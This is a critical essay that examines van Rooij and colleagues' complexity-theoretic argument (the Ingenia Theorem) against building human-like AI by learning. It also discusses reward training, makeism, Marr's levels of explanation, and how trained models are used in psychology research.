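Engineers might try to avoid the difficulty by building separate systems for vision, language, planning and other abilities, and then connecting them. Van Rooij and colleagues reject this idea with an argument by contradiction:

1. Suppose a tractable procedure can produce approximate models of all the parts of human cognition.
2. Suppose another tractable procedure can connect these parts into a model of the whole.
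3. Running one procedure after the other is also tractable.
4. Engineers would then have a tractable way to model all of cognition, which the authors take the theorem to rule out.

At least one of the two suppositions must therefore be false. If engineers can build the parts, they cannot feasibly connect them.

Step 3 is correct. If the first procedure takes n² steps, it can write down at most about n² bits. If the number of steps the second takes is the cube of its input length, it needs about n⁶ steps, which is still polynomial. But step 4 depends on the same unproved premise about human behaviour as the claim about the whole mind, so the argument gives no independent reason to accept that premise.

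Engineers who work on parts of a system can also get information that Dr. Ingenia lacks, because she sees only situations and the final behaviour. Suppose a response depends on ten components, and there are a million candidate programs for each. If she can test only complete systems, she may have to try 10⁶⁰ combinations, whereas engineers who can test each component separately need at most ten million tests.

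Hirahara's sources don't allow this shortcut, because the samples contain the secret bit but not the unhidden shares that produced it. For human abilities, engineers can often collect the missing data, for example by matching recorded speech with transcripts or asking people to write down each step of a calculation. The theorem doesn't cover learners that are given such data.

The parts may still be hard to connect. Testing components separately works only if engineers know what each component should do. Van Rooij and colleagues stress that people can bring any belief to bear on any new problem, and they see this generality as the main reason cognition is so hard to explain or replicate. A person who works out why a chess opponent left the room angrily may combine knowledge of chess, manners and the opponent's marriage. Dividing the mind into separate abilities could miss this capacity to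 combine knowledge. This is a serious objection to building a mind piece by piece, but it comes from cognitive science and doesn't depend on the theorem.

The authors also apply their conclusion to single capacities such as language, because each involves an unlimited range of situations. But the brightness example showed that an unlimited range doesn't make a task hard to learn, so showing that language is hard to learn would require a proof about linguistic behaviour in particular.

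### Behaving like people and performing as well as they do

The claim that machine learning cannot produce AGI combines two goals, human-like behaviour and human-level performance. The formal problem covers only human-like behaviour, because a behaviour counts as a success only if a human might show it.

Performing well and behaving like a human can conflict. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, in a game where it made a move that it estimated a human would choose only once in 10,000 cases. If no human would ever have chosen that move, it would count as an error under AI-by-Learning.

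The following year, DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing against itself, with a reward for winning and no human games. It won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. Its training used no samples from D, so AI-by-Learning doesn't describe how it learned.

Go is a narrow task with fixed rules, and van Rooij and colleagues would rightly deny that AlphaGo Zero is AGI. But developers now train general language models in a partly similar way. They first train a model to predict text that people have written, which resembles AI-by-Learning. They then give it tasks with checkable results, such as maths problems with known answers or programs that must pass tests. The model attempts each task several times, a checker marks each attempt right or wrong, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Wulff and Mata describe models trained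 on such verifiable outcomes as a recent development aimed at solving multi-step problems.

The two stages have different targets:

- Imitation: maximise the average of log p(b | s) over pairs (s, b) drawn from D, where p(b | s) is the probability that the model gives to behaviour b in situation s.
- Reward: maximise the average of r(s, b) over the tasks s and the model's own attempts b, where r(s, b) is 1 if the checker accepts the attempt and 0 if it doesn't.

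Human behaviour determines the best solution for imitation training but not for reward training. In the bat-and-ball puzzle, suppose 60 per cent of people answer 10 cents and 40 per cent give the right answer, 5 cents. A perfect imitator would be wrong six times in ten. Reward training pushes the model towards answering 5 cents every time, and this gain in accuracy makes it less human-like, reducing its overlap with human frequencies from 100 to 40 per cent.

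In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1-Zero, a model that was first trained on text in the usual way and then practised on problems with checkable answers, without human-written solutions to imitate. Its share of correct answers on a 2024 American mathematics competition for strong school students rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent, well above the average for human competitors. In July 2025 a version of Google DeepMind's Gemini solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. These results show human-level performance on difficult tasks, but they do not show whether the models beat chance in the paper's sense or closely match human behaviour, because nobody compared their answers with the range of answers that people give.

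Reward training still depends on the model first learning to imitate human text. A model that solves a problem in 15 per cent of its attempts has a 93 per cent chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, so there is usually a success to reinforce. If it succeeded once in a million attempts, that chance would be 0.0016 per cent, and the model would learn almost nothing. The imitation stage has to produce a model that finds right answers often enough for reward training to reinforce them, but the model doesn't have to be a close copy of a person.

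A version of the Ingenia Theorem also applies to learning by reward. The solver for Perfect-vs-Chance can give a reward learner a string x, let it guess the bit y and reward a correct guess. If a fast learner could turn such rewards into a good program of at most k bits whenever one exists, the solver could test the learner's programs as before and distinguish the two cases. So, under the same assumption about NP and BPP, no fast method of learning by reward works for every checkable task. Like the original theorem, this result doesn't identify the tasks on which a particular method fails, and these may be tasks that people can't do either.

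Many human activities, such as writing a novel or comforting someone, produce results that nobody can mark as simply right or wrong. Ying and colleagues argue that for subjective matters such as humour and moral judgement, researchers have to compare a system with the distribution of human responses, because no other standard is available. They add that copying human errors may even be counterproductive for proving theorems or predicting protein shapes. Van Rooij and colleagues therefore have some reason to treat human-likeness and performance together in subjective matters, but not in mathematics or programming.

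Their conclusion about AGI also depends on how they define it. They describe AGI as human-level AI that can "incorporate arbitrary beliefs to solve arbitrary new problems". If "arbitrary" includes every satisfiability formula and every source with hidden keys, no tractable system can qualify, assuming that NP is not contained in BPP. But people can't solve all these problems either, so they wouldn't meet this standard for human-level intelligence. If AGI only has to handle new problems about as well as people do, the theorem doesn't rule it out.

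## Judging the view that minds are computable but cannot be built in practice

Van Rooij and colleagues accept computationalism, the idea behind the engineering project, and deny only that engineers can feasibly reproduce a mind. These positions are consistent because a program can exist even if nobody has a feasible way to find it, just as the factors of a 400-digit number can.

Better-known critics of AI have raised different objections. John Lucas in 1961 and Roger Penrose in 1989 argued that minds are not computational at all. They started from Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. They claimed that human mathematicians can see that such a statement is true, so no algorithm can match them. If they are right, the program that Dr. Ingenia is looking for does not exist. John Searle argued in 1980 that a computer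 could give all the right answers in a conversation by manipulating symbols and still understand none of it. He supposed, for the sake of argument, that engineers already have the program that van Rooij and colleagues think they cannot find, so a fast method for learning human behaviour would refute van Rooij and colleagues but not Searle.

Minds exist, so some physical process has produced them. That process, evolution, took a very long time and never had to match a record of behaviour, so it is not a counterexample to a theorem about learning from samples. But it shows that anyone who says minds "cannot be built in practice" needs to say by what method and in how much time. The Ingenia Theorem concerns one method, finding a program from samples, while the paper's argument against makeism is about building minds in general.

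### Makeism from Simon to Lehnert

Makeism, as van Rooij and colleagues define it, has three parts:

- (a) It is possible to build cognition in a computer.
- (b) Building it is enough to explain it.
- (c) Building it is necessary to explain it.

All makeists accept (a) and (b), and some also accept (c). The authors coined the word and say that nobody had clearly separated makeism from computationalism before. They are therefore sorting earlier researchers into a category those researchers did not have.

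Van Rooij and colleagues begin their history in 1957, when Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, announced that "there are now in the world machines that think". He expected such machines to handle the full range of human problems "in a visible future". In 1963 Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman described the field's working hypothesis, which was that human thought is information processing, that researchers can explain it completely, and that they can then program a digital computer to do the same. Van Rooij and colleagues see the mistake in the last step, where computationalism becomes a claim about what engineers can build.

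The authors' main example of how this promise shaped research is Wendy Lehnert's 1977 work on question answering. Lehnert asked what experiment could reveal how people answer a simple question like "What's your name?" She proposed writing a program that embodies a theory of the process, running it and studying where it fails. The authors tentatively read this as expressing, or at least encouraging, (a) and (b), and they leave open whether she accepted (c).

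Some researchers dissented at the time. In 1963 the psychologist Ulric Neisser wrote that expecting machines to think as people do means misunderstanding human thought. Earl Hunt suggested in 1968 that programming was better for studying how people should think than for testing how they do think. By 2006 Pat Langley, who works on both AI and human cognition, was complaining that AI researchers had spent twenty years moving away from psychology.

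The theorem is a poor explanation for why early enthusiasm for building minds faded, though van Rooij and colleagues find the decline unsurprising given their result. Simon and Lehnert wrote programs by hand, using theories about how people reason, rather than searching for programs that fit a sample of behaviour. They could also choose which situations to study. The engineer in AI-by-Learning has no such theories and cannot choose the situations. Simpler possible explanations are slow computers, the labour of writing down everyday knowledge, and the funding cuts that followed James Lighthill's critical 1973 report in Britain.

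### Explaining a capacity without building it

The authors keep most of Lehnert's argument. They agree with her that psychologists learn too little from experiments alone, that computational ideas help, and that a model's failures are informative. They drop only the assumption that the model is, or will become, the thing it models.

Van Rooij and colleagues' alternative relies on three levels of explanation that the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished in his 1982 book *Vision*. A theorist can describe the problem a system solves, the algorithm it uses, or the physical parts that carry out the algorithm. They illustrate the difference with sorting.

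Suppose the problem is to put a row of numbered cards in ascending order. You might use bubble sort, which goes along the row repeatedly and swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order, or insertion sort, which takes one card at a time and slots it into place among those already sorted. Both methods return the same row for every possible input, so nobody can tell from a record of inputs and outputs which one you used. Brains, computers, water pipes or a group of people could also carry out either method. With ten algorithms and four kinds of machinery, forty theories fit the same behaviour.

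Even saying that you sort cards goes beyond the data. If nobody has ever given you more than ten cards, your behaviour also fits the hypothesis that you sort rows of up to ten cards and reverse longer ones.

Other kinds of data, such as timing, can narrow the choice. If ten cards are already in order, insertion sort needs nine comparisons, while the simplest version of bubble sort needs 45. If the cards are in reverse order, both need 45. Somebody who is much faster with ordered rows is therefore probably not using the simplest bubble sort. But a bubble sort that stops after a pass without swaps also needs only nine comparisons for an ordered row, so this timing difference doesn't rule it out.

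Van Rooij and colleagues add two tests that need no new data. A theory must not claim that the mind solves a problem no algorithm can solve, such as determining for every possible computer program whether it will ever stop. It also must not claim that the mind solves an intractable problem, which the tractable cognition thesis rules out. Both tests concern what the mind under study can compute, not what scientists can build.

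They also accept computer simulations as a kind of thought experiment. A modeller can remove connections from a small network to see whether a proposed mechanism could produce the errors that patients make after brain damage. If it does, the mechanism is a possible explanation of those errors, but the simulation does not show that patients' brains work that way, and the network is not a small-scale copy of a patient's mind.

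### The 2021 result about explaining minds

Three of the six authors had already studied the difficulty of finding such explanations. Rich, de Haan and colleagues (2021), in *How hard is cognitive science?*, remove every source of uncertainty from a scientist's work and ask whether finding an explanation then becomes easy. Their scientist is Dr. Conjectura, the forerunner of Dr. Ingenia. Her problem has this form:

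The input is a limit K on the length of an explanation and a set of error-free observations, each pairing a situation s with a behaviour b.

The task is to find a description, no longer than K, of a function F that assigns a set of possible behaviours to each situation, such that b ∈ F(s) for every observed pair of situation s and behaviour b. If no such description exists, the answer is "none".

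The limit exists because an explanation has to fit into an article or a book. F must also belong to a class that the scientist considers plausible, and she must describe it in a given scientific language. In a second version of the problem, she has to describe an algorithm step by step, not just the function it computes.

Rich and colleagues prove the same results for both versions. Without a limit on the length of descriptions, no algorithm can solve the problem for some languages. With a limit, the problem is computable because an algorithm can try every description in turn. But for some languages no tractable algorithm solves it, even if every function the language can describe is tractable. In that case, checking a proposed explanation against the observations is also tractable, so Dr. Conjectura could recognise a good explanation if she found one by luck. The problem remains intractable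 even if the explanation only has to fit half of the observations.

The words "for some languages" matter because, in a language that allows lists, Dr. Conjectura can meet the condition without any search by copying out her observations, if the length limit leaves enough room. As in AI-by-Learning, a tight length limit is a large part of what makes the problem hard.

The condition b ∈ F(s) is also easy to satisfy in some cases. One is an example from Rich and colleagues, in which a person chooses any option whose subjective value is at least t. Suppose somebody picks tea on Monday and water on Tuesday from the same menu. If Dr. Conjectura gives every drink the value 1 and sets t to 1, her theory fits these choices and any others the person might make, because it allows every choice. Rich and colleagues write that their results hold under other definitions of consistency, and a stricter definition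 would exclude this theory.

In a dialogue at the end of the paper, Dr. Conjectura objects that she has already narrowed her search to one type of cognitive architecture. The reply is that the space of possibilities remains astronomically large for any architecture with non-trivial computing power, even if the system has few internal states and follows simple rules. This is plausible given that Mark Gold showed in 1978 that finding the smallest finite-state machine that fits given data is NP-hard. However, his result concerns the worst case among all the data sets that such machines could produce. Neither his result nor the 2024 proof establishes whether data from people are among the hard cases.

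Rich and colleagues advise cognitive scientists not to turn theory-building into a fixed procedure and to tolerate an unlimited variety of approaches. This advice follows from their theorems if it is read as a warning against a universal procedure, but the theorems do not show that a procedure for a particular family of theories must fail.

### Decoys, and what a match with people can prove

If so many mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, a system may behave like a person and work quite differently. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, examine how researchers reason when an artificial neural network matches human behaviour or brain scans. They reconstruct a common argument as follows:

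1. If a model correlates with human data, it does what humans do.
2. This model correlates with human data.
3. Therefore it does what humans do.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the first premise, that a model which correlates with human data does what humans do, is false. A clockwork clock and a digital clock show the same time, yet nobody could learn about gears by opening the digital one. Researchers do have reason to accept the reverse, that a model which does what humans do will correlate with human data. But using this to infer from an observed correlation that the model does what humans do is a fallacy, known as affirming the consequent.

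Guest and Martin also point out that researchers do not apply the first premise consistently. Engineers can alter a photograph of a panda so slightly that people notice nothing, yet a network will label it a gibbon. Such a network does not do what humans do, so if the premise were true, the network would not correlate with human data either. Researchers do not draw that conclusion, and usually say instead that the network needs different training or a better design.

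This is a sound criticism of anyone who treats a correlation as proof, but correlations can still be useful evidence, because scientists rarely rely on strict deduction. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model uses the same mechanism as people, and that a model with the right mechanism passes a certain test 90 per cent of the time. If models with other mechanisms pass 30 per cent of the time, a pass raises the probability from 10 to 25 per cent. If they pass only 3 per cent of the time, it rises to about 77 per cent. This calculation uses only the direction of inference that Guest and Martin accept, from mechanism to data. A pass is stronger evidence when the test is harder for a system that works differently, which supports Guest and Martin's demand for more careful argument and van Rooij and colleagues' demand for harder tests.

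Van Rooij and Guest cite Guest and Martin when they call AI systems decoys, but the earlier argument supports a weaker claim. Guest and Martin allow that a model might be exactly like human cognition, and deny only that a match would establish this. Calling a system a decoy means asserting that it is not like a human mind. Van Rooij and Guest rely on the Ingenia Theorem to assert this about systems in general. Without the theorem, researchers have to show it for each system separately, as Bowers and colleagues did for Centaur's short-term memory.

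### How the later article restates the theorem

The 2024 article says that existing AI systems cannot capture human behaviour "even approximately". Van Rooij and Guest make an almost equally sweeping claim in the main text of the preprint of *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, a short review for psychologists that appeared in *Current Directions in Psychological Science* in 2026. They write that AI systems cannot approximate human cognition and behaviour "in any reliable way".

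A footnote gives a more cautious reading of the theorem, in which AI systems cannot predict human-level performance on cognitive tasks "in a domain-general sense" but may predict or mimic people on "well-circumscribed tasks". This reading fits Centaur's uneven results better.

However, the theorem does not distinguish between broad and narrow tasks, and the hidden keys and the brightness example show that a narrow task can be hard and a broad one easy. The footnote's claim would therefore need a definition of domain-generality and a separate proof. The footnote also leaves unclear the status of language, which the 2024 article treats as a capacity that machine learning cannot feasibly capture.

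The preprint also makes a stronger claim than the 2024 article. Van Rooij and Guest write that no tractable account of capacities such as reasoning and planning will be found through machine learning "or otherwise". They cite the 2021 paper for "or otherwise", but in that paper Rich and colleagues explicitly allow that a scientist might find a satisfactory explanation by luck and recognise it. If human cognition is tractable, as van Rooij has long argued, then a tractable account of it exists. The 2021 theorems rule out only a reliable general procedure for finding explanations.

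### Trained models as instruments and as theories

Many psychologists take a more favourable view of AI. The Association for Psychological Science's *What Do Human and Machine Minds Have to Offer Each Other?* introduces the journal issue that contains van Rooij and Guest's article, to which Judith Fan of Stanford University also contributed. Fan recommends generative AI for studying how people create pictures, stories and music. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *How artificial intelligence is transforming psychology*, Dirk Wulff, one of Centaur's developers, values AI for the amount of data it lets psychologists analyse and expects it to change some of the field's basic concepts.

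Researchers can use AI as an instrument without accepting makeism. For example, Binz and colleagues used Centaur to improve a theory of how people in one experiment chose between two products rated by experts who differed in reliability. A language model generated the hypothesis that people count the favourable ratings and consult the most reliable expert only to break a tie. The researchers then looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and this rule did not. In those cases, people had often sided with a more reliable expert against the majority. A revised rule that weighs both considerations together predicted the choices about as well as Centaur. Anyone can read and test this short rule, and the researchers used Centaur only to find where the first version failed.

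The use of models in place of participants is more contentious, and van Rooij and Guest call it "a recipe for shoddy science". *AI Surrogacy in Psychological Research* (2025) discusses the drawbacks of such substitutes but describes them as promising for generating, screening and refining preliminary hypotheses. Screening can be useful even if the model is a poor copy of a person. Suppose a laboratory has 100 hypotheses, of which ten are true, and time to test ten of them on people. If it picks at random, it will test one true hypothesis on average. If it first screens them with a model that keeps 70 per cent of the true ones and 20 per cent of the false ones, seven of the 25 that remain are true, and ten tests will include almost three true hypotheses on average. The evidence still comes from testing people. The benefit depends on the model keeping true hypotheses more often than false ones,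 which the laboratory has to check.

Wilka Carvalho and Andrew Lampinen defend a larger role for trained models in *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science*, first posted in 2025. They argue that theories based on simple laboratory tasks may not generalise, and that cognitive scientists should study more natural behaviour with models that can perform the same complex tasks. This comes closer to makeism because it requires a working model. But they also want to understand the processes and principles by which the model works, so they do not treat building it as sufficient.

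A study of face recognition by Katharina Dobs, Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues (2023) is a good example of what such models can contribute. People are much worse at recognising faces that are upside down, and psychologists have long taken this as a sign that the brain processes faces in a special way. Dobs and colleagues found the same weakness in networks trained to recognise faces, but not in networks trained to recognise objects. A network trained to tell cars apart also had trouble with upside-down cars. The weakness may therefore result from specialising in any kind of thing normally seen the right way up.

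This finding addresses why a recognition system might have this weakness, but it does not reveal the steps by which people recognise a face, as Guest and Martin would rightly insist. Van Rooij and colleagues approve of simulations that show how a phenomenon could arise, and the face networks do that. The remaining disagreement is about whether a trained network can count as a theory when nobody has described its inner workings. Van Rooij and Guest say no, and compare such a network to the tables that let sailors predict the tides long before anyone explained them by the pull of the moon. The comparison is fair for a network used only to make predictions. It fits the face study less well, because Dobs and colleagues varied the training and observed what changed, which is how one tests a causal explanation.

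### The case against makeism without the theorem

If the theorem does not apply to human behaviour, part (a) of makeism remains open. The 2024 paper's case against (b) and (c) depends heavily on (a) being false, but (b) and (c) also have weaknesses that do not depend on (a).

Parents are a counterexample to (b), since they produce new minds without being able to explain how a mind works. An engineer who obtained a perfect artificial mind by training would similarly have a working system but no explanation of why it works. Unlike a parent, she could open it, copy it and change one part at a time, but the explanation would come from those experiments, which building the system would only make possible. The theory of the tides is a counterexample to (c), because nobody had to build a moon to develop it. Neither argument requires any complexity theory, and both would hold even if AGI arrived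 next year.

The claim that cognitive science cannot be automated is less secure. Van Rooij and Guest base it partly on the intractability of generating theories, and in *Critical Artificial Intelligence Literacy for Psychologists* they also oppose leaving scientific theorising to AI products. But Rich and colleagues assume that cognitive scientists can only perform tractable computations. On that assumption, every theory a scientist has found came from a tractable computation in somebody's head. The intractability result limits human theorists as much as machines, so it gives no reason to expect machines to do worse.

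Van Rooij and Guest accept that the limit applies to people. They think scientists can only propose theories, many of them badly wrong, and analyse them rigorously. A machine could propose theories for people to analyse in the same way. Van Rooij and Guest also warn that researchers who delegate this work will lose the skill to do it and may overlook important lines of inquiry. Testing these claims about researchers' behaviour would require studies comparing researchers who use such tools with those who do not.
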